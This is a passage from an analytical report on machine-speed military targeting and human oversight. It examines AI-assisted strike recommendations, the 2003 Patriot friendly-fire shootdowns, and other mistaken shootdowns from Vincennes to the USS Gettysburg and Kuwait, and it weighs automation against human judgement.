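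Machine tempo also affects how many strikes a command makes before it learns of such an error. Egypt Independent reported that about a week passed before evidence emerged inside the military that old intelligence was partly to blame. At the first day's rate, which may not have continued, a command would strike about 7,000 targets in a week. Annett and Giordano warn of a worse case, in which a command judges the results of its strikes using the same data that was used to recommend them. If that data listed a school as a naval building, the command would count the school's destruction as a success.

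Keating reports that Palantir later upgraded Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before it makes a recommendation. Central Command also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Such checks could catch an error like the one at Minab if the software compares new images with old ones and can read analysts' notes in other systems. If it only re-reads the same record, it will repeat the error, and reviewers may be more confident in the target because it has passed a second check.

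### The case for speed

Some attacks leave a supervisor no time to approve each engagement individually. CSIS counts about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones in Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, along with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. The drones averaged 170 a day, but attackers can send many at once to overwhelm the defence. If 60 drones arrive within ten minutes and each approval takes 30 seconds, one supervisor can approve only a third of the engagements. Three supervisors could keep up only if they divided the drones perfectly and never paused.

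CSIS concludes that human operators will be unable to handle the tempo of unmanned warfare. The argument is strong for air defence, because the targets are machines and a missed drone may kill people within minutes. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, calls automated air defence the closest precedent for AI targeting, but notes that it works within narrow limits that people set in advance. Choosing targets for an air campaign also involves asking whether a lawful strike is wise, and Summers argues that no fixed rule can answer that. He wants allied governments to redesign oversight for machine-speed targeting, because the present form cannot survive it. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure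 control.

Faster software can also give the supervisor more time. Suppose an interceptor must launch within 50 seconds of detection. If the computer takes 30 seconds to classify the object, the supervisor has 20 seconds left. Cutting classification to 10 seconds leaves the supervisor 40, which in the earlier example raises the chance of stopping a wrong shot from 51 to 72 per cent.

The same choice arises in planning. A staff with 100 working hours and two hours of preparation per target can prepare 50 targets. If software cuts preparation to ten minutes, the staff could prepare 600 targets and check none of them, or prepare the same 50 and spend an hour and 50 minutes checking each one.

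## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American fighter attacked a Patriot radar that was tracking it. After the first shootdown, Patriot units added a check on automatic firing, and the second happened with that check in place.

### An automatic mode inherited from Safeguard

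Patriot keeps a human in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which was briefly in service in the 1970s.

Safeguard's task was to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where objects are much easier to confuse. Hawley argues that the Army never fully grasped the difference. Patriot's automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing and gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use this mode.

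In the Gulf War of 1991, crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step. According to Hawley, the Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot and relied on the automatic mode more than it should have, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft.

Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War was in doubt. Theodore Postol, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Congress about problems in its performance. One Scud had killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a timing error in Patriot's software. Ding (2024) writes in *Machine Failing* that specialists already knew of the error and had developed a fix, but gave the fix low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

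Trust in Patriot therefore grew from a partly inaccurate record. Hawley warned against the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992, but the Army later reduced its crews' experience and training. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 official guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

### The Tornado, 23 March

A Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, as the aircraft was descending through 17,938 feet towards its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died instantly. Some accounts give the date as 22 March because it was still that day in London. The fullest public account is the summary of the British board of inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

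The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, flying straight at them. They tried to identify it by *identification friend or foe* (IFF), in which a ground station sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. They received no reply and fired in self-defence.

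Several faults led the battery to mistake a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. The computer's criteria for such a missile were based on many different types from around the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF, though these would not have helped if the whole transponder had lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

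The board found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different intervals, but neither account explains the discrepancy.

The board concluded that if the crew had waited for more radar data, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

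A person appears to have approved this shot. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) says that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that the operator accepted the computer's mistaken identification. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Human approval offered little protection because the symbol and the missing reply both supported the mistaken identification, and the crew had no independent information to check them against.

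### The F-16, 24 March

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the battery's radar, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt, and the battery had not launched anything.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports that the Patriot crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover, and that the radar mistook the F-16 for an enemy. So no one was at the controls to use the veto.

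Accounts differ on why the pilot fired. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reported that the pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile system. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the Patriot was preparing to launch and that the pilot averted disaster by firing first. Both accounts could be true, since a radar lock looks threatening whether the battery is friendly or hostile.

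Pilots had begun to treat Patriot as a danger. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes a history by Lambeth, in which aircrews caught by a Patriot radar manoeuvred violently, released chaff to confuse it and called for the battery to break its lock. This reaction could have been self-reinforcing, because Patriot's computer classified objects partly by their flight profile, and a pilot who dived to escape might have looked more like a missile. No source describes a case where this happened.

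### The F/A-18, 2 April

Some Patriot crews had seen false missile tracks before the war began, as Riggs (2004) reported in *Blue On Blue* after being embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the system's manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations centre and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs's team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them. An internal Army report later found that a battery in Jordan had experienced the problem before the invasion, but that Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait never received the information.

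On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from near Karbala. A Patriot battery identified one of them as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also identified a missile and concluded that it was under attack. According to Central Command's findings, summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made operators at all three places "increasingly confident".

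That confidence would have been justified if the reports had been independent. Suppose the odds are 100 to 1 against a missile, and each station is ten times as likely to report a missile when there is one as when there isn't. Three independent reports change the odds to 10 to 1 in favour. If a single fault produces all three reports, they provide no more evidence than one report, and the odds become 10 to 1 against.

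The reports may well have had a common cause. Ding writes that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false ballistic-missile tracks. Hawley also attributes the track to interference between radars, and believes the battery fired at a missile that did not exist. As the interceptor approached, it switched on its own seeker, searched for the missile and found the F/A-18. Central Command's simpler account is that operators mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, but in both accounts several stations agreed that there was a missile when there was none.

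Riggs's sources say that an officer at the command centre told the forward battery to bring up its launchers, and that two missiles launched before anyone could check whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The crews were euphoric when their screens showed that the target had been destroyed, but it was an aircraft, and the missiles had killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

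About 100 miles to the south, the label for the second F/A-18 on another battery's screen changed from unknown object to ballistic missile. According to the same sources, the battery's officers had orders to launch, but they examined the flight data first and did not fire. They had more time because they were further from the supposed threat, which supports the idea that the forward crew lacked time, though waiting was also safer for them.

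These details are less certain than those of the Tornado case. Riggs had left the forward battery before the shootdown and relied on unnamed sources to describe it. None of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working.

### How the standby check failed

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This gave commanders a chance to review the target first, but it also meant that an order to ready a launcher would let the computer fire if the system was still in automatic mode.

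| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires if an operator approves |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

When the false track appeared on 2 April, the battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare for an engagement, and the order would have done that in semi-automatic mode. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know they were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

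According to the Central Command summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Riggs's sources and Hawley say the order was to bring up the launchers. If they are right, the summary describes the order's effect rather than what the director meant by it.

The standby check also gave people the wrong decision to make. An officer who makes a launcher ready in automatic mode gives advance permission to fire at any track the computer classifies as a valid target, whereas an operator who approves an engagement permits an attack on only one track. If two false tracks and one real missile appeared together, the order needed to stop the missile could also release shots at the false tracks.

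The check also did not address the most likely cause of the first shootdown. If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had approved the shot, the problem was the crew's poor information rather than automatic firing. A second look helps only if the person taking it has better information, and on 2 April the command centre was looking at the same false track as its batteries.

If its launchers had been ready in automatic mode, the battery would probably have fired at the false track anyway, and sooner, so it would be too strong to say that standby caused the second shootdown. This check may still have added to the danger, because a director who expected to make a further decision later had less reason to examine the track before giving the order. That fits Hawley's account, but the public sources do not include the director's own explanation.

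An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, argues that blaming human error in such cases draws attention away from the automation.

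### Oscillation, or separate errors and repairs

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire on their own judgement, even in self-defence. The units could engage only when the controlling Air Force headquarters specifically authorised it, which often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows. In Hawley's words, this "took Patriot out of the fight". Riggs's sources say the forward battery still had authority to fire in some circumstances on the day after the shootdown, so the change may not have reached every unit at once. That day, the battery's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles, but the crew did not trust the system and held fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

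This can be called an oscillation because of how far the Army and Air Force swung. Within two weeks, Patriot went from firing on a computer's classification to being unable to respond to most ballistic missiles in time. The second correction looks like an overshoot, because it removed protection against real missiles along with the danger to friendly aircraft. It did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The policy also changed direction over a longer period. The Army advised against automatic mode in 1984, embraced it after 1991 and lost the authority to use it freely in 2003.

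The case against is stronger for the events of 2003. Both corrections were towards caution, so they did not alternate. The Army made one by changing the state of its launchers, and the Air Force made the other by changing who could authorise a shot. A dead transponder and a broad missile classification led to the first shootdown, and false tracks led to the second, so a battery could have shot down the F/A-18 even if the Tornado had landed safely.

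The longer history, from 1984 to 2003, is suggestive but too short to settle the matter. Hawley's warning came 11 years before the Army acted on the problem. If that was the loop's delay, the delay equation gives a full cycle of 44 to 55 years near the stability limit, so the record covers less than half a cycle.

The clearest self-reinforcing feedback in these events took place within seconds on 2 April, when each station's report strengthened the others' belief in a missile that did not exist. A correction made between the two shootdowns failed, and a much larger one followed. The aftermath resembles hysteresis more than oscillation. In 2017, after years of changes to software and training, Hawley reported that the Air Force still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot. This may mean that trust had not recovered along with the system's performance, or that performance had not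 improved enough to justify restoring trust.

### Two wrong shots in eleven

Published figures for Patriot's error rate in 2003 differ because some include an incident involving an F-16. US batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so Hawley counts two fratricides in 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. Ding includes the F-16 incident and counts three in 12, or 25 per cent. The Defense Science Board also counts three fratricide incidents, but only two in which Patriot fired. The 18 per cent figure is the better measure of mistaken shots because Patriot did not fire in the F-16 incident.

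Sources also differ slightly on the successes. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* states that Patriot destroyed all nine Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board was confident about eight and judged the ninth a probable success.

The danger to an average flight was much lower than either percentage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500. But with more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile, even a tiny error rate produces a large share of wrong shots. A mistake on one sortie in 1,000 would have meant 41 engagements of friendly aircraft. The Board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units, each able to track many flights, had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft.

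### Competing explanations

The Defense Science Board mainly emphasizes identification and communications. It found that the encrypted form of IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that American air defence systems did not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". The British inquiry supports both points, since a transponder reply would have saved the Tornado and a wider air picture probably would have helped.

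According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, transponders had jammed in earlier tests and exercises because they received too many electronic requests to identify themselves. This could create a feedback loop, because a battery that repeats its request when it gets no answer would make the jamming worse. The briefing includes no report of this happening in either shootdown, and the Tornado's transponder had a separate fault. Better IFF might not have saved the F/A-18 if the battery was firing at a track that did not correspond to a real object.

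Hawley puts more weight on misplaced trust and poor training. He argued in 2007 that engineers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without checking whether people could do that job. The Army then drilled crews in routines and put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own board of inquiry criticised the use of such a lethal system by "crews trained to such a limited standard". These practices led to automation bias, which experiments have also found in trained professionals.

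This explanation fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18. The crews Riggs observed did not trust the system blindly. They had spent weeks trying to tell false tracks from real ones, and one soldier initially doubted the first real Iraqi missile, but they had no quick way to test their doubts. Riggs's sources say that the track on 2 April looked unlike any false one the crew had seen.

Ding points to an earlier cause, the way the Pentagon buys software. Under the traditional waterfall method, contractors complete requirements, design, coding and testing in sequence, so soldiers don't try the system until late in development. In control terms, this delays feedback from users until the basic design is too expensive to change. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the fault remained and crews' training did not cover it.

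Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information. The crew that spared the second F/A-18 is evidence against this, although they had longer to decide. Ding also treats the false tracks as hard to foresee during development, but they were known in Jordan and Kuwait before the shootdown. Warning other units and telling them to check a target's speed might have helped without any new software.

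For comparison, Ding describes the software that planned flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed loading problems within 12 hours. Feedback can work this quickly, but some mistakes that are tolerable in flight planning are unacceptable in a missile system.

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which is similarly automated. The Army made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy involved several trained sailors in identifying a track and taught them that the equipment could fail. This suggests that organisations can give very different roles to people who use similar machines.

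The comparison does not show that the Navy's approach is safer. An Aegis crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that a Navy cruiser more recently shot down one of the Navy's own jets. Ships and land batteries also face different threats and traffic. Under the 1991 Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote, crews were to assume a contact was an enemy if it gave no correct IFF reply and time was short. A crew following that rule might have fired at the Tornado too.

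Scharre classes the shootdowns as *normal accidents*, a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow for failures that become inevitable over time in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. He also points out that identical machines can fail in the same way at the same time, whereas people in the same situation often decide differently. On 2 April, several batteries' screens showed false missiles, but one crew fired and another waited.

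These explanations overlap more than their different emphases suggest. The Defense Science Board also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, and Ding draws heavily on Hawley's work. They differ most in what they imply the Army should fix first. Identification faults explain much of the Tornado case, while the standby arrangement and the false tracks explain more of the F/A-18 case. Ding's argument helps explain why known weaknesses remained in 2003, but not why the director's order had an unintended effect that night.

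### What changed, and what kept recurring

The most direct fix was a feature called *Weapon Safe*. Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that it prevents automatic engagements, as keeping launchers on standby had done, but requires operators to consent explicitly to attacking a track. Operators again make a decision about the target, and readying a launcher no longer amounts to permission to fire.

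The Army also improved the software that classifies and matches tracks, and gave battalions satellite radios to reach higher headquarters. It added situations like those of 2003 to training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. In Britain, the officer who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warnings cover every kind of IFF failure.

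A major software update, Post-Deployment Build 6, was meant to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq. The Army tested it with a new coordination centre modelled on the combat information centres of Aegis ships, because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough to run engagements. Crews trained for the test from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. According to Hawley, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network connections, were still "all-too-frequent".

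That result supports Hawley's emphasis on training over the view that better software alone would solve the problem, because the crews had again missed their performance targets before the test. It is weaker evidence for or against Ding's argument, since the new software came through much the same acquisition system as the old. Hawley does not give the number of simulated fratricides, so the test cannot show whether the error rate had fallen since 2003.

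Hawley's team later showed that a more demanding form of practice worked for Patriot crews. Units bought some of the training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. After another trial, the Pentagon's testing director found that Patriot required more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017, Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when crews faced unscripted events they had not trained for.

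## Other mistaken shootdowns, from Vincennes to Kuwait

On 2 April 2003, the Patriot crews believed a false track that their own equipment had produced. In other mistaken shootdowns, people misread correct information from their equipment or did not know that it had failed. We can compare these cases by what the equipment showed, what people believed, how long a correction took, and whether one error led to the next.

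### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its data, so the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare what the computer showed with what the crew reported.

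The airliner left at 10.17 a.m., 27 minutes late. The ship's radar detected it almost at once, and a sailor soon reported a military transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. A sailor who checked the airline timetable did not find the flight. By about 10.20 the captain was treating the aircraft as a possible threat, and 3 minutes 40 seconds later decided to fire. The ship launched missiles at 10.24.

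The recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily through about 12,000 feet on a civil air route, transmitting a civilian code. Crew members told the captain it was an F-14, descending and gaining speed. Fogarty concluded that the sailor had probably left the IFF cursor over the airport and picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. He found no equipment fault behind the reports of a descent and pointed to stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people fit the data to the attack they expect.

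This was almost the opposite of automation bias, since a crew that had believed its computer would have held fire. But the computer made it hard to see whether the airliner was climbing or descending. The large screens did not show altitude, so someone had to compare successive numbers on a small display. The airliner's track number also changed when the ships' data link merged two reports of it. Kristen Dotterway's 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School describes how the link gave the old number to a distant Navy aircraft that was descending. Anyone who called up the old number would have read the Navy aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

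According to *Machine Failing*, choices made during software development made the Vincennes crew likely to fail. Investigators usually call something a software failure only if the code does not meet its requirements, and Aegis met its requirements.

The captain had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but waited until it was about 10 miles away. The extra time did not help, because the crew continued to report falsely that the aircraft was descending. An officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. The ship sent seven of its ten radio warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, so the airliner's silence seemed to confirm the threat. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, watched the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

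An earlier disaster may have influenced the Vincennes captain's decision to fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the frigate did not fire back. The Navy then revised its rules of engagement to encourage captains to defend their ships sooner. If that change made the Vincennes quicker to fire, the Navy overcorrected, replacing a failure to fire with a mistaken shootdown. The two Patriot errors, by contrast, were both mistaken shootdowns. Two events are too few to establish an oscillation, though, and a captain who believed an F-14 was diving at his ship might have fired under the old rules too.

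### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Flight 752 left Tehran at 6.12 a.m. on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq. Iranian air defences were expecting retaliation. A mobile missile unit hit the airliner just before 6.15, and all 176 people aboard died.

Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board found in its final report of March 2021 that the unit had moved shortly beforehand and that its crew had not realigned the launcher's system with north. The bearings it displayed were therefore wrong by 107 degrees, so the radar showed an airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport as a target approaching the capital from the south-west.

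The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The rules required an operator without contact with the centre to hold fire, but this operator fired. The investigators' timeline leaves less than a minute between detection and launch. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guard's aerospace force, had earlier said that the operator had ten seconds to decide. As with the Tornado in 2003, the two figures may measure different intervals.

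The rules put a second person in the loop by requiring the operator to get permission from the centre. But the launcher could fire without the centre's consent, so the rule depended on the restraint of an operator who believed a cruise missile was coming. Giving the centre more time to respond would not have helped, because nobody there knew there was a launch to stop.

The track stayed on the screen after the first missile exploded, and the operator fired a second about half a minute after the first. The usual corrective feedback worked as designed, but on the wrong target. The radar return showed the operator that the aircraft was still flying but gave no new evidence of what it was.

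Much of this evidence comes from Iran, whose forces shot down the aircraft. In June 2021, a Canadian forensic team reported that it had found no evidence that the attack was premeditated. It held Iranian authorities responsible for the conditions that led to the attack, including their failure to close the airspace, and criticised Iran's account as incomplete.

### USS Gettysburg

On 21 December 2024 UTC, already 22 December in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two Super Hornets (F/A-18 fighters) returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The Navy released its investigation a year later. Air Force Times reports that the cruiser launched the two missiles between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. UTC. The first brought down one jet after its crew had ejected. The second missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser also targeted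 a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen had launched that night, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. IFF should have corrected this mistake, as should Link 16, a radio network over which ships and aircraft share positions and identities, so that friendly aircraft appear as friendly on everyone's screens.

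Link 16 and IFF had both been failing for weeks. On the night of the shootdown, Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The IFF faults were intermittent, which made them harder to notice. Sometimes the screen showed old replies, sometimes encrypted replies did not appear, and sometimes the system failed to match a reply to its track. The people on watch did not know that IFF was not working. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were sound.

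That belief changes how a crew interprets a missing reply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 20 friendly aircraft for every missile among unidentified tracks. If friendly aircraft fail to reply 1 per cent of the time and missiles never reply, a silent track is five times as likely to be a missile as a friendly aircraft. If IFF fails half the time, a silent track is ten times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile. A crew that does not know its IFF is faulty will make the first calculation when it should make the second.

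Other sources of information also failed that night. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having radar problems. The Houthis responded to American strikes sooner than expected, so the carrier's staff reassigned strike aircraft to air defence, which surprised the cruiser's captain. Observers aboard the Gettysburg then came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew's system labelled the two jets "unknown".

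At 11.25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had misidentified as a missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have ordered the cruiser to cease fire or to break off an engagement already under way, but gave no such order for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people aboard the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

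The correction was therefore about five times slower than the action it had to correct. Even with half the delay, the order would have come two and a half minutes after the first launch and more than a minute after the second. To prevent the second launch, someone would have had to respond to the first launch within about a minute. The second crew survived because a missile ran out of fuel, so the near miss is not evidence that the loop corrected itself.

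One false picture is enough to explain both launches, so the second shot does not show instability either. Nothing in the published findings suggests that firing at the first jet made the crew more likely to fire at the second. The events before that night look more like a broken feedback loop. The crew had repeatedly experienced the IFF failures, but information about them did not properly reach senior officers, who could have ordered repairs or extra checks.

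The investigators held the captain responsible. They found that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the available information, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The cruiser had operated with its strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites poor integrated training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion, but omits the IFF and Link 16 faults. On its own, it suggests that the Navy mainly needed to train people better. But one Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem extended well beyond cruisers, and another said that the service had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting Aegis deficiencies.

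### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war in Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and noted that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time.

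Kuwait operates Patriot batteries, and some commentators quickly linked the losses to the 2003 shootdowns. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) described a general consensus that a Patriot was responsible, but said human error might be the cause. *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, called the event "a precise recurrence" of the earlier failures.

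The Wall Street Journal instead reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles at the American jets soon after Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). The newspaper cited people familiar with initial reports. Newdick's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes video that supports their account, unverified but apparently genuine, showing an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. Central Command's statement fits this account too, since fighters are part of a country's air defences.

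If the report is right, a person made the mistake at close range. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, but considered even that barely plausible. Pilots can misidentify aircraft even when they see them. In 1994, American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi gunships and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. The damage to the F-15Es over Kuwait suggests that heat-seeking missiles hit them. The F-15E has no sensor to detect such missiles, so the American crews probably could not have radioed a warning before they were hit.

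No final investigation had appeared by early December 2026. In June, Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) still called the single-pilot account uncorroborated. The Iranian pilots, who had an obvious interest in claiming credit, said on state television that their low-level raid on an American camp had caused the confusion. Laird's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* attributes the losses to air defence operators with a cluttered radar picture. The October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists three jets destroyed by friendly fire but gives no cause. The case is therefore only provisional evidence of human error, and it cannot count as evidence against automation.

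The same caution applies to an American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes Central Command's preliminary finding that another US aircraft had targeted it, but the finding does not explain how the mistake happened.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the equipment showed | What people believed | Correction | Did one error lead to another? |
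|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | A climbing airliner | A descending F-14 | None in 3 minutes 40 seconds | Probably, as false reports supported one another |
| Flight 752 | A real aircraft on a false bearing | An incoming cruise missile | Message never reached the centre | Yes, the surviving track drew a second missile |
| Gettysburg | "Unknown" tracks and unreliable IFF | Cruise missiles, with IFF working | Almost five minutes | No sign of it |
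| Kuwait | Not public | Not public | None before the third jet was hit | Unknown |

In the three cases with published investigations, a person decided to fire, so it is hard to blame automation alone. As with the Tornado, human approval was weak protection against a false picture. The cases also have no common remedy. Greater trust in the computer would have saved Iran Air 655, but less trust in the display might have saved Flight 752. The Gettysburg's crew needed to know which of their systems had failed. A faster cease-fire order could at best have prevented the cruiser's second launch, and would have helped neither airliner unless someone had first recognised the mistake.

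The harm in these engagements came from the first uncorrected action or the one immediately after it. They all ended before long decision delays could cause growing swings.

### Engagements that nobody counts

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that human operators slow an air defence system but also prevent mistaken shootdowns. Governments investigate when their forces shoot down an aircraft by mistake, but they rarely investigate cases where an operator correctly refused to engage or software correctly identified a friendly aircraft.

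An invented example shows how misleading this bias can be. Suppose air defence computers make 1,000 wrong recommendations to fire. Crews who must approve each shot receive 950 of them and reject 90 per cent, so 95 lead to shootdowns. The other 50 go to systems that fire without approval, and all lead to shootdowns. Investigators would find that a person had approved about two-thirds of the mistaken shots and might conclude that approval is useless, although it had prevented 855 shootdowns. The same bias can hide the benefits of automation, because nobody opens an inquiry when a computer's correct label keeps a frightened crew from firing.

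Most recorded cases of restraint come from incidents that ended in disaster. The captain of the Sides judged the airliner harmless, and investigators learned of this because the Vincennes shot it down. The Patriot crew that spared the second F/A-18 in 2003 is known for a similar reason. Hindsight also distorts the record. An investigator who knows that a target was friendly can easily spot the clues that pointed that way, but the crew had to pick them out from others that suggested an attack.

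Air Force Times cites a chart in the Gettysburg investigation showing that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. That count alone is not enough to estimate how often crews make the mistake the Gettysburg's crew made. An estimate would also require the number of friendly aircraft that ships tracked over the same period, and the number of times a crew nearly fired at one and stopped.

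## Two opposing loops: escalation at machine speed

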